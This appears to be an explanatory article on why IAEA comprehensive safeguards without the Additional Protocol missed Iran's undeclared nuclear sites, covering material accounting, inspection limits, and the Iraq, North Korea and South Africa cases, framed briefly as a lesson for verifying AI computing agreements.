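# Why comprehensive safeguards without the Additional Protocol missed Iran's undeclared nuclear sites, and what this means for checks on AI computing

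## Iran's inspection agreement and the sites it did not bring to light

Iran has had a nuclear inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) since 15 May 1974. The agreement requires Iran to report all its nuclear material (uranium, plutonium and thorium in the forms that inspections cover), and IAEA inspectors have checked these reports since the mid-1970s. In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group announced that the government was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak, neither of which Iran had declared. By November 2003, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), Iran had acknowledged 18 years of work on centrifuge enrichment and 12 years on laser enrichment. It had also separated a small amount of plutonium.

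Some proposals for international agreements on AI would have a verifier check the chips and data centres that a state or company declares. Such a verifier might be as badly placed to notice an undeclared data centre as the Agency was to notice Natanz. How far the parallel holds depends on why the inspectors missed Iran's undeclared sites. They may have lacked the right to look, or they may not have known where to look, and fixing one of these problems does little to fix the other.

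### The two materials for a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs a core of highly enriched uranium or plutonium. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction. Nearly all the rest are the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually with gas centrifuges. The operator converts the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride (UF6), and feeds it into a rotor that spins at very high speed. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas nearer the centre a little richer in uranium-235. A single centrifuge achieves very little, so operators pipe many together into a cascade.

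Fuel for Iran's power reactor at Bushehr contains 4.5% uranium-235 and weapons-grade uranium about 90%, as the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The Agency counts uranium as highly enriched from 20% upwards. Most of the uranium-238 that must be removed to reach 90% is already gone at 4.5%. If 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are enriched and, for simplicity, no uranium-235 is lost, reaching 4.5% means removing about 844 atoms of uranium-238. Going on to 60% removes another 144, and going from 60% to 90% removes only 4 more. A plant that makes reactor fuel can therefore also make bomb material if its owner continues enriching.

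Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and the operator then has to dissolve the irradiated uranium and separate the plutonium chemically. This step, called reprocessing, takes place behind heavy shielding because the material is intensely radioactive. Some reactors use heavy water, which contains a heavier kind of hydrogen, and can run on natural uranium, so a state could produce plutonium without an enrichment plant. Nakamura and du Preez explain in *Iran and the IAEA* that the heavy water plant at Arak caused concern because the reactor at Bushehr does not use heavy water, and with both an enrichment plant and a heavy water reactor Iran could have produced either enriched uranium or plutonium. However, heavy water, centrifuges and buildings are not themselves nuclear material, which limits what a state has to report.

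### The treaty, the Agency and the two agreements

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states, all of which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and, under Article III, accepts safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection by the Agency. In exchange, it may develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Iran joined in 1970 and has always argued that this includes enrichment. According to Nakamura and du Preez, a member may build the whole chain of fuel production as long as it complies with its safeguards agreement, so an enrichment plant at Natanz was not in itself a breach. Iran is still a member, although its parliament was debating withdrawal in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate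 possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

The Agency's inspectors work under a Director General, who reports to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member countries that meets about once a quarter. The Board decides whether a state has complied with its agreement and can refer the case to the United Nations Security Council. It found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 and has since reported the country to the Council, according to the headline of the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Neither the Board nor the inspectors can enter a site without the state's permission.

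To meet Article III, a state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Iran's is INFCIRC/214, which follows a model the Agency published in 1972, INFCIRC/153. Kerr and Nikitin (2017), in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, explain that older agreements covered declared material at particular facilities, whereas a comprehensive one covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities, whether or not the state has declared it. The state lists its material and facilities and supplies design information, which describes each facility, and inspectors compare the lists with what they count and measure. In practice, however, Kerr and Nikitin write that the Agency's ability to inspect and obtain information under such an agreement is limited to what the government has declared.

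This gap became clear in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons programme that yearly inspections of declared facilities had almost entirely missed. In 1997 the Agency's members adopted a model for the Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), a voluntary second agreement that a state can add to its safeguards agreement. A state that does so declares much more, including fuel-cycle research that does not involve nuclear material and the manufacture of certain centrifuge parts. Inspectors also gain complementary access, the right to visit places that routine inspections do not cover, at short notice and for stated purposes.

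Having the Protocol in force also allows the Agency to draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful use. According to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2023), the Agency drew this conclusion for 72 countries for 2021. For 45 other countries, which had a comprehensive agreement but no Protocol in force, it concluded only that the *declared* material had stayed in peaceful activities.

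### Correctness and completeness

The extra word in that second finding marks the difference between correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if what it says is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that should be in it. Suppose a woman accurately reports her salary and the interest on her savings on her tax return, but omits an account abroad. The return is correct but incomplete. A tax inspector could not find the foreign account by checking the figures she entered, because none of them depends on it. The inspector would need information from outside the return, such as a notice from the foreign bank or a tip from her former husband.

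In 1991 Iran imported about 1,800 kilograms of natural uranium in three chemical forms and did not report it to the IAEA. According to the IAEA's June 2003 report, Iran acknowledged the shipment in February 2003, after the supplier state (China, according to Nakamura and du Preez) had confirmed it in response to repeated enquiries. Since the Agency had asked more than once, it must have had some suspicion before the supplier answered. But it lacked confirmation for years, and that confirmation came from another government's records, not from Iran's.

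### Which agreement applied when

Iran has never ratified its Additional Protocol. It has applied the protocol twice, for a total of a little over seven of the more than fifty years its safeguards agreement has been in force, and stopped both times. The dates below come from the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

| Period | What Iran applied | What opened the period |
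|---|---|---|
| 15 May 1974 to December 2003 | Safeguards agreement only | The agreement entered into force |
| December 2003 to February 2006 | Safeguards agreement, and the Protocol voluntarily | Iran signed the Protocol on 18 December 2003 |
| February 2006 to 15 January 2016 | Safeguards agreement only | Iran ended its voluntary application |
| 16 January 2016 to 22 February 2021 | Safeguards agreement, and the Protocol provisionally | Iran began formal provisional application, alongside its nuclear deal with the major powers |
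| Since 23 February 2021 | Safeguards agreement only | Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the deal |

The periods in which Iran applied the Additional Protocol are slightly less clear-cut than a table suggests. Iran promised to act in accordance with the Protocol on 10 November 2003, five weeks before signing it. This earlier, voluntary application rested on a declared policy, which Iran withdrew by letter in February 2006. In 2016 Iran applied the Protocol provisionally under Article 17(b), which allows a state to do so before ratifying it.

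The last row needs a larger caveat because Iran has carried out little of the safeguards agreement since the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025, although the agreement remains legally in force. An Iranian law of 2 July 2025 suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The Director General replied that Iran could not suspend the agreement under any circumstances, a position repeated in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that inspectors had still not seen the bombed sites.

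### Five sites and the people who pointed to them

In June 2003, the IAEA wrote only that the media had reported on Natanz and Arak in August 2002. Nakamura and du Preez and the Arms Control Association trace the disclosure to an Iranian opposition group. The United States publicly confirmed both facilities in December 2002. It is less clear who revealed the Kalaye workshop and the laboratory at Lashkar Ab'ad. In its June and August 2003 reports, the IAEA referred to "open sources" without naming them.

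| Site | What it was | When it became known | Who pointed to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Two centrifuge plants under construction, a pilot plant for about 1,000 machines and a commercial one for over 50,000 | August 2002; Iran declared both in February 2003 | An Iranian opposition group |
| Arak | A heavy water production plant under construction, with a research reactor to follow | August 2002; Iran confirmed the plant in February 2003 | The same group |
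| Kalaye Electric, Tehran | A workshop that made centrifuge parts and, as Iran later admitted, tested centrifuges with UF6 | The Agency raised it with Iran in February 2003 | Unnamed open sources |
| Lashkar Ab'ad | A laser laboratory that housed a pilot plant for uranium enrichment | The Agency asked about it in May 2003 and visited in August | Unnamed open sources |
| Fordow | An enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom | September 2009 | Iran, in a letter to the Agency, days before American, British and French leaders made the site public from their own intelligence |

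All five sites came to light in years when Iran was applying the safeguards agreement without the Additional Protocol. The last column gives some reason to doubt that the Protocol would have exposed them. The first public pointers came from exiles, published reports or, at Fordow, Iran itself, shortly ahead of foreign intelligence services, and never from a routine inspection. The right to visit at short notice is most useful when inspectors already know where to look. The table also has a bias that no one can correct for, since it can list only sites that somebody eventually revealed.

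Outside tips were not reliable either. The open sources that mentioned Lashkar Ab'ad also mentioned Ramandeh, where inspectors found a centre mainly engaged in agricultural studies. In October 2003 inspectors followed similar reports to three locations at Kolahdouz, an industrial complex in western Tehran, and saw no work they could link to enrichment. If the Agency acted on every such report, many of its visits would be to places like these, and each time it would have to persuade or oblige the state to let inspectors in.

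By February 2003 the IAEA knew the name of the Kalaye workshop and had a fair idea of its purpose. It asked to visit and take environmental samples, which are swipes of surfaces that can pick up traces of uranium. Iran at first declined, saying it had to allow such visits and sampling only if an Additional Protocol was in force. The IAEA accepted that Iran did not have to declare a workshop for centrifuge parts, and based its request on Iran's stated policy of openness. Inspectors entered part of the site in March and all of it in May, and took samples in August.

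The rules had gaps elsewhere as well. No comprehensive safeguards agreement requires a state to declare a heavy water plant, so Iran did not have to report the one at Arak. Until 26 February 2003, Iran had to submit design information for Natanz no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could build there for years without having to tell anyone. The failures that the Agency listed in June 2003 therefore concern the uranium imported in 1991 and the places that had handled it, not the construction at Natanz. At Lashkar Ab'ad, however, Iran used undeclared uranium metal in laser experiments without the Agency's knowledge, although the existing agreement plainly obliged it to report this.

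A state's declaration of a site may not give its exact location. In June 2025 Iran told the Agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due there on the day the air strikes began. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported, the Agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. For the five older sites, the 2003 records contain evidence that inspectors missed them because they lacked both rights and information, in proportions that varied by site.

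## How inspectors check the nuclear material a state declares

The inspectors who visited Iran's declared sites from the mid-1970s carried out something close to an audit, checking the state's figures against each plant's records. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153, sets out this procedure and was the model for Iran's agreement.

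### From the initial report to the count

The state sends the Agency an initial report on all the nuclear material covered by the agreement. The report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. On this timetable, Iran had until 30 June 1974 to report what it held on 31 May. The Agency builds a single national inventory from the initial report and updates it from later ones.

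Inspectors can check the initial report through ad hoc inspections, which give them access to any location where the report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates there is nuclear material. So from the start, where inspectors go depends largely on what the state reports.

For each facility, the state also supplies design information, including the plant's purpose, capacity and location, the layout of the equipment that handles nuclear material, and the operator's methods of measuring and recording that material. Inspectors may visit to check the description. The Agency then uses it to define material balance areas, each covering all or part of the plant. The operator must be able to measure all nuclear material that enters or leaves each area and count what is inside. The IAEA Bulletin's *Ready for negotiation* (1971), which summarizes the new rules, mentions that a state can ask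 for a separate area around a commercially sensitive step. Inspectors can then measure what enters and leaves that step without studying the process.

The operator keeps a running account for each area, recording every batch of uranium that arrives or leaves. The state sends the Agency an inventory change report within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change occurred. The last physical count, adjusted for all changes since then, gives the book inventory, which is the amount that should be there. Usually once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory by measuring what is actually there, and inspectors come to verify it.

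They cannot measure everything, so they take the operator's list of items and test a random sample. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA gives a formula for the size of the sample:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items on the list, and β is the risk the Agency is prepared to take of missing a diversion. D is the smallest number of items someone would have to empty to obtain the amount the Agency is worried about. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, and the Agency is worried about the loss of 8 kilograms. Someone would have to empty four cans to obtain that much. Inspectors must test 88 cans to have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the emptied cans, or 32 to have a 50% chance.

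A state could instead take 40 grams from every can and leave none empty. Inspectors therefore count and weigh items, measure their radiation, and send small samples to a laboratory, where analysis can reveal much smaller shortfalls. But N is still the number of cans on the operator's list. If the operator keeps a can in another building and leaves it off the list, inspectors cannot select it, however many cans they check.

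Between visits, the Agency relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, and camera images can show whether anyone has moved material. With both, inspectors do not have to remeasure the same uranium at each visit. INFCIRC/153 describes these measures as complementary to the accounts, which remain the main check.

### The material balance

After the count, the operator and the inspectors can close the balance for each area:

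**material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − measured closing inventory**

Take an invented plant that makes reactor fuel from natural uranium. It starts the year with 20.0 tonnes, receives 85.0 tonnes, ships 84.2 tonnes and has a measured 20.5 tonnes at the end:

20.0 t + 85.0 t − 84.2 t − 20.5 t = 0.3 t

According to the books the plant should hold 20.8 tonnes, so 0.3 tonnes are unaccounted for. In a store that holds only whole fuel assemblies, this difference should be zero, and anything else points to a mistake or diversion. Plants that process powder, liquid or gas almost never get zero, because scales and laboratory tests are slightly inaccurate and some uranium stays behind in pipes and filters. The difference can even be negative, so that the plant appears to have gained uranium.

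Suppose the errors in the four figures combine to a standard deviation of about 0.4 tonnes. The IAEA normally treats a result as statistically significant only if it is more than two or three standard deviations from zero, which here means 0.8 or 1.2 tonnes. An inspector would therefore pass a shortfall of 0.3 tonnes. Even with no uranium missing, measurement error would produce a shortfall at least that large in about 23% of years. The same shortfall would pass at a plant with better instruments. The IAEA expects a uranium fuel plant to achieve an error of about 0.3%, or roughly 0.26 tonnes on 85 tonnes of uranium, and 0.3 tonnes is well within two standard deviations at that level of error.

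An operator could take the 0.3 tonnes and still pass the balance if the records were otherwise honest and inspectors attributed the gap to measurement error. This would be a slow way to get material for a bomb, since at 0.3 tonnes a year it would take 33 years to reach the Agency's threshold of 10 tonnes for natural uranium. The Agency also adds up the results over several years. If the errors in each year were independent, the standard deviation of the total after ten years would be about 1.3 tonnes, while 3 tonnes would be missing, which would start to look suspicious. In practice the test is somewhat weaker, because a badly calibrated scale can produce the same error every year. An operator can also falsify the records, for example by inventing process losses, as Iran did with some of the uranium it used in secret experiments.

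Large plutonium plants are harder to check. The expected error for plutonium at a reprocessing plant is 1%, so if a plant separates 800 kilograms a year, the standard deviation is about 8 kilograms, which may be enough for a bomb. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), three specialists with long experience of the system, acknowledge in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* that at some planned reprocessing plants, accounting could not have detected the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium over a year.

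### How much material, and how soon

The Agency calls its thresholds "significant quantities", meaning the approximate amount of each material for which the possibility of making one nuclear weapon cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses during manufacture. Each material also has a detection time, within which inspectors should be able to detect that a significant quantity is missing.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection time |
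|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 t | 1 year |

The detection times roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA puts this at 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for their pure compounds, one to three months for material in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for natural and low-enriched uranium. The two sets of figures do not match well for plutonium metal, because a state could finish the parts almost three weeks before the one-month detection time ended, although it would also need time to transport the material and assemble the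 weapon.

These estimates assume that the state has already built all the plants it needs, tested its processes and made the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. For natural uranium this is a large assumption, because the state would need a working enrichment plant that the Agency did not know about, or a secret reactor and reprocessing plant. Carlson and colleagues confirm that the detection times allow for such undeclared plants.

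The Agency planned its inspections as though a secret plant might exist, but it sent inspectors to the declared stores. This made sense as long as the secret plant needed declared uranium, because inspectors could notice the uranium leaving without finding the plant. It would not help if the state had another source, such as the natural uranium Iran secretly imported in 1991, although that came to less than a fifth of a significant quantity.

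### The limits on access

Once the state and the Agency have agreed on the detailed arrangements for a plant, paragraph 76(c) of INFCIRC/153 gives routine inspectors access only to the plant's records and to agreed "strategic points". These are places, such as the entrance to a store, where inspectors can measure or monitor nuclear material. The Agency selects them when it examines the design information. If the state has supplied no design information for a site, the site has no strategic points, and routine inspectors cannot go there. Only a special inspection, which requires consultation with the state, could give them wider access.

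Paragraph 8 allows the Agency to require only the minimum information it needs for its work. It also allows a state to insist that inspectors study especially sensitive designs on the state's premises.

Paragraphs 78 to 80 limit the time that inspectors spend at each plant. The Agency measures this time in person-days, and one person-day is one inspector at a plant for up to eight hours. The maximum depends on how much material the plant holds or handles in a year, measured in effective kilograms. One effective kilogram equals one kilogram of plutonium or 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

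- A plant with no more than 5 effective kilograms may receive one routine inspection a year.
- A larger reactor or sealed store may receive 50 person-days a year.
- A larger plant that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5%, may receive 30 × √E person-days, where E is the number of effective kilograms, or 450 person-days if that is more.
- Any other larger plant may receive 100 + 0.4 × E person-days.

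The hypothetical fuel plant ships about 8.4 effective kilograms a year, so the Agency can inspect it for at most about 103 person-days a year. The limit for the plutonium plant, with 800 kilograms a year, is about 849 person-days. The Agency must keep the actual number as low as it can. It must also give notice of most visits, a week for the fuel plant and 24 hours for the plutonium plant, although it may make some routine inspections without warning. The state can object to individual inspectors before they are assigned to it.

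The cap on inspection days probably mattered least in Iran's case. More days at declared plants would hardly have led inspectors to Natanz, where Iran was building a separate plant that no strategic point covered. The rule limiting routine inspectors to strategic points was a bigger obstacle, because it would have kept them out of Natanz even if they had heard of it.

### Why states wanted these limits

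A committee open to all the Agency's members negotiated the text in Vienna over 82 meetings between June 1970 and March 1971. Nearly 50 countries took part. The NPT required West Germany and Japan to open their nuclear industries to inspectors, but did not require this of the United States, Britain or the Soviet Union.

Ungerer (1971), West Germany's representative in Vienna, described the negotiations in *Safeguards*. Several states with significant nuclear industries had signed the NPT but would ratify it only if they were satisfied with the inspection rules. They feared inspections would hold back their economic and technological development. Ungerer listed the provisions that reassured them, including the use of strategic points, the cap on inspection effort, the limit on the information states had to provide, and the protection of commercial secrets. States outside the treaty and some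 developing countries also did not want to pay more for other countries' inspections.

Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, writing in the same collection, wanted the Agency to rely mainly on national accounts and statistical analysis. Imai argued that inspections were supposed to deter diversion and were different from "internationally-sponsored spy activities". Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission argued that inspecting at strategic points would give inspectors fewer chances to pick up commercially valuable information, and that the Agency did not have the resources to run every plant's accounts itself. Kratzer also insisted that inspectors make their own measurements, because the inspected state's word was not enough.

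The Agency's previous rules already required it to keep both information and inspections to a minimum (reprinted in *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). The new agreements had a wider scope, and in return states got more definite limits on what inspectors could see and how long they could stay.

The people who described this bargain in 1971 had just spent months negotiating it, so they had reason to praise the result. Still, Ungerer's main claim is plausible. Without an agreement on inspections, some countries might not have ratified the treaty, and the Agency would then have had less access to their plants. The negotiators mostly argued about what inspectors would see inside declared factories. None of the five accounts in the collection discusses how inspectors might find a factory that a state had not declared.

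### What a clean result covers

Under paragraph 30, the technical result of this work is a statement of how much material is unaccounted for in each material balance area over a certain period, and how accurate that figure is. If inspectors find no sign of diversion, the Agency can conclude, as Carlson and colleagues put it, that the material "placed under safeguards" remained in peaceful activities or was otherwise adequately accounted for.

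The Agency uses similar wording for India, Israel and Pakistan, whose agreements cover only particular items. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* quotes the Agency's conclusion that items "to which safeguards had been applied" remained in peaceful activities. The qualification is obvious for these countries because they are known to have other nuclear material, but it is easier to overlook for a country that has promised to declare everything.

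The Agency knew in the 1970s and 1980s that a state might run an entirely undeclared programme, with no material passing to or from the state's declared plants. Carlson and colleagues write that the Agency expected such a programme to leave no signs that inspectors could detect with the methods they had.

The invented fuel plant shows why. Suppose the state wants 5 tonnes of natural uranium for a secret enrichment plant. If it takes the uranium from the fuel plant without recording the removal, the closing inventory falls from 20.5 to 15.5 tonnes. Material unaccounted for rises to 5.3 tonnes, more than 13 standard deviations from zero, and inspectors would demand an explanation. If the state instead buys the uranium abroad, doesn't report it and sends it straight to the secret plant, none of the fuel plant's four figures changes, so the balance is still 0.3 tonnes and inspectors accept it.

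## The duty to check completeness and the weak means of doing so

The uranium the invented state bought abroad should also have been under inspection. Paragraph 1 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model agreement, commits a state to accept safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" on its territory or under its control. Source material is mainly natural uranium and thorium, and special fissionable material is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. Under paragraph 2, the Agency has the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all of it. Neither paragraph makes an exception for material the state has failed to report.

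### A broad duty with narrow access

The access rules do not match this duty, because routine and ad hoc inspections both start from what the state has declared. A state can also legally keep some material out of the accounts. Under paragraphs 33 and 34, the full procedures begin only when uranium is pure enough for fuel or enrichment. Before that stage, a state must report what it imports and exports, but not what its own mines and mills produce. It can also ask the Agency to exempt up to 10 tonnes of natural uranium, which is one significant quantity.

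The Agency did not fully use its powers. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, trace its neglect of completeness both to the text of the safeguards agreements and to how the Agency applied it. For example, inspectors had a continuing right to recheck a plant's design but rarely did so, and the Agency did not systematically read what others published about a state's nuclear work. It may have assumed that other governments' intelligence services would notice a secret programme and tell it where to look. In the year before the 1991 Gulf War, governments were tracking and intercepting purchases for Iraq's secret centrifuge programme, but they did not give the Agency evidence of these purchases, perhaps because they could not name a site either.

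Few governments wanted the Agency to conduct its own searches. Carlson and colleagues quote an early view that inspectors "roaming around in sovereign States" in search of secret plants would be unacceptable to everyone. Even in 1993, when the Agency's advisers proposed stronger measures, Germany worried that it would look like an "international police force" and India feared "police on the prowl".

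### What a clean inspection is worth

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a state has a secret weapons programme with its own uranium, plants and staff. Inspectors then check all the declared plants and find everything in order. They would get this result whether or not the secret programme existed, since nothing at the declared plants depends on it. The analyst should therefore still put the chance at 10%.

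Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

**chance after a clean result = (p × m) / (p × m + 1 − p)**

Here p is the chance of a secret programme before the inspection, and m is the chance that inspectors miss it if it exists. The formula assumes that a state without a secret programme always gets a clean result. Checks of declared plants always miss a programme with no link to them, so m is 1. With p at 0.1, the formula gives 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 10%. Better scales and more frequent visits do not change this figure, because they leave m at 1.

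Now suppose that inspectors can search the whole country and have a 60% chance of finding a hidden site if there is one, so m is 0.4. If they find nothing, the chance of a secret programme falls to 0.04 / 0.94, or about 4.3%. A second search with the same chance of success would lower it to about 1.7%, but only if the two searches could fail for different reasons. If the site is inside a mountain and both searches rely on satellite pictures, the second adds very little.

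Accounting does help if the secret programme draws on declared material. Suppose 100 of 1,000 states like this one have secret programmes. Half of the programmes take uranium from declared plants, and inspectors catch 90% of these. The other half have their own supply, and inspectors catch none of them. Inspectors then catch 45 programmes and miss 55, of which 50 have their own uranium. The chance that a state with a clean result has a secret programme is 55 in 955, or about 5.8%. The real share of missed programmes with their own uranium might be even higher, because a state that expects inspectors to notice missing uranium has a good reason to find it elsewhere.

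### Iraq in 1991

After the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors worked in Iraq under Security Council Resolution 687, which gave them far wider access than the country's safeguards agreement did. Their discoveries at the Tuwaitha research centre were especially embarrassing because the Agency had already been inspecting three declared facilities there, two research reactors and a fuel laboratory. In other buildings at the site, which routine inspectors had no access to, Iraq had separated plutonium, produced uranium compounds and tested electromagnetic separation. This enrichment method uses magnets to bend a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms curve more sharply.

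Larger plants stood elsewhere in Iraq, including two for electromagnetic separation at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat. Iraq fed its secret conversion plant with uranium concentrate from its own works at Al Qaim, which produced more than 100 tonnes. This concentrate was not pure enough for the full safeguards procedures to apply, so Iraq did not have to report how much it made or where. Iraq also held large stocks of concentrate imported from Niger and Portugal, but its programme did not need them. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, it declared these stocks properly and did not misuse them. The accounts for the imported concentrate could therefore be entirely accurate while the weapons programme went ahead.

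Wider access rights would probably have exposed the work at Tuwaitha, since inspectors were already visiting the site, but would have helped less with the plants elsewhere. Ash Sharqat was still being built, and Iraq had no firm obligation to report it yet under the 180-day rule. At least one government suspected Tarmiya before the war but had the wrong technology in mind, and the first inspection team went there with instructions to look for centrifuges. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the Agency could have followed up this lead a year earlier without much stronger evidence. Carlson and colleagues put more weight on the lack of information about specific locations.

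Even after the war, the inspectors needed tips from governments to make good use of their new rights. Intelligence led the second team to places where Iraq was hiding separation equipment, and the sixth team to a large store of documents about the weapons programme. Iraq was the first country where the Agency took environmental swipe samples, a technique that only national intelligence services had used before.

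### Special inspections, step by step

INFCIRC/153 did contain one provision that could take inspectors to an undeclared place, the special inspection. The procedure has up to six steps.

1. The Agency decides that it has grounds for one. Under paragraph 73, it may want to check a special report, in which a state reports an unusual loss of material. It may also consider that the state's information and the results of routine inspections are "not adequate" for it to fulfil its responsibilities.
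2. The Agency and the state consult immediately, as paragraph 77 requires.
3. If the state agrees, inspectors get access to the additional information or locations.
4. If the state disputes the need for access, it can ask the Board to consider the matter, and either side can go to arbitration. Each appoints one arbitrator, these two elect a third, and the decision is binding (paragraphs 21 and 22).
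5. If the Board decides that access is "essential and urgent", it can call on the state to grant it without delay, even if arbitration has begun (paragraph 18).
6. If the Board finds that the Agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion, it can report the state to the Security Council (paragraph 19). The state cannot take this finding to arbitration.

On paper, the Agency can seek a special inspection if it has good reason to think that it knows too little, even without evidence of a diversion. In practice, Rosenthal and colleagues write, people came to regard special inspections as confrontational and thought that the Director General should seek one only with a compelling case. Inspectors also cannot enter against the state's will, although the Board can impose consequences for a refusal.

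After the discoveries in Iraq, the Agency's Secretariat (its permanent staff under the Director General) asked the Board to confirm that special inspections could cover undeclared places. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the Agency's right to conduct them, but added that they "should only occur on rare occasions". Rosenthal and colleagues find this wording ambiguous. The Board may have expected few violations, or it may have wanted special inspections to be a last resort even when the Agency suspected a violation.

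The Secretariat had also wanted to use information that governments collected through "national means", a diplomatic term for intelligence. The Board's decision did not mention this, which disappointed Germany and Belgium. The German representative insisted that the Director General had the authority, and indeed the responsibility, to use all information regardless of its source. The use of intelligence was the more important half of the proposal for finding hidden plants, because the Agency could hardly ask for a special inspection without naming a place.

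### Where the Agency used them

In one of the two cases Rosenthal and colleagues describe, Romania's government itself asked for a special inspection to clear up nuclear activities under its predecessor. This shows that the procedure can work when a state wants to cooperate, but it did not test the procedure on a state with something to hide.

North Korea provided that test. Its safeguards agreement entered into force on 10 April 1992, and it declared a reactor and a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. It told the Agency that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single campaign, from a few dozen damaged fuel elements. But when inspectors analysed plutonium samples and swipes from the plant, they found signs of several campaigns. The United States suspected that North Korea had removed much more fuel in 1989, perhaps the reactor's entire core. It gave the Agency satellite images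 of two undeclared structures near the plant that looked like disguised stores for radioactive waste. Analysing the waste could have helped to show how much plutonium North Korea had separated.

North Korea refused access, saying these were military buildings with no connection to reprocessing. In February 1993, Director General Hans Blix requested a special inspection under paragraphs 73 and 77. When North Korea rejected this too, the Board used paragraph 18 for the first time and demanded access. North Korea refused again and threatened to leave the NPT. The Board then found North Korea in breach of its agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which also failed to make North Korea comply. Talks with the United States led to a freeze at Yongbyon under IAEA supervision.

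The Agency thus caught North Korea in a false declaration without an Additional Protocol. It could do this because the hidden work had left traces in a declared plant, which is the exception in the probability example. The Agency also knew which two buildings it wanted to see, but the special inspection did not give it a way to get inside them.

At about the same time, South Africa gave inspectors far more freedom than North Korea did, although both countries had the same type of safeguards agreement. South Africa had enriched uranium outside safeguards before it joined the NPT in 1991, and the Agency's member states asked the Director General to verify that its inventory was complete. The South African government wanted the world to believe its account, so it allowed inspectors to go wherever they thought necessary. They investigated a nuclear test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, under a concrete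 pad used for vehicle maintenance, and an abandoned facility just outside the fence of a nuclear site. In 1993, partly under pressure to explain these finds, the government disclosed that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. The Agency eventually found no indication that the inventory was incomplete.

### Why the Agency did not invoke one in Iran

The Agency did not invoke a special inspection when it began to ask about Iran's hidden sites in 2002 and 2003. Its reasons have to be inferred. It had no location to name in a request until somebody pointed to a site. Once it had a location, it could get in by asking Iran for a visit, although this took time. Goldschmidt (2008) reports in *IAEA Safeguards* that the Director General asked in September 2002 to visit Natanz and Arak. Iran and the Agency planned the visit for October, but inspectors did not arrive until late February 2003.

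A formal demand might not have been any faster. The North Korean precedent suggested that a state could refuse, threaten to leave the treaty and still keep inspectors out. The legal case for a demand at Natanz and Arak would also have been awkward, because Iran had not been obliged to declare either site.

The case for a special inspection was stronger at the Kalaye workshop, where the Agency suspected that Iran had done enrichment work. Any test with uranium there would have involved undeclared nuclear material. But the Agency relied on Iran's goodwill, so Iran could largely set the timing. Goldschmidt, a former head of the Agency's safeguards department, notes that Iran had considerably modified the premises by the time inspectors could take samples. If the Agency had requested a special inspection, an early refusal would at least have gone formally before the Board.

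### What the Agency could do without new authority

In 1993 the Secretariat started Programme 93+2, a review of the whole safeguards system that it hoped to finish in time for the 1995 NPT conference. It divided the proposed measures into those that existing agreements allowed and those that needed a new legal instrument. It proposed to act at once on the first group, which included the measures below. The legal bases given are those in the Secretariat's 1996 evaluation, which Rosenthal and colleagues reprint.

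| Measure | Basis in INFCIRC/153 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental swipe samples | Paragraph 74, which allows "other objective methods" of proven feasibility | Only at places that inspectors may already enter |
| Unannounced routine inspections | Paragraph 84 | Only at strategic points |
| Earlier design information | Paragraphs 42, 45 and 49 | Depends on the state to report the plant |
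| Records of past production and closed plants | Paragraphs 3 and 62 | Depends on the state to supply them |
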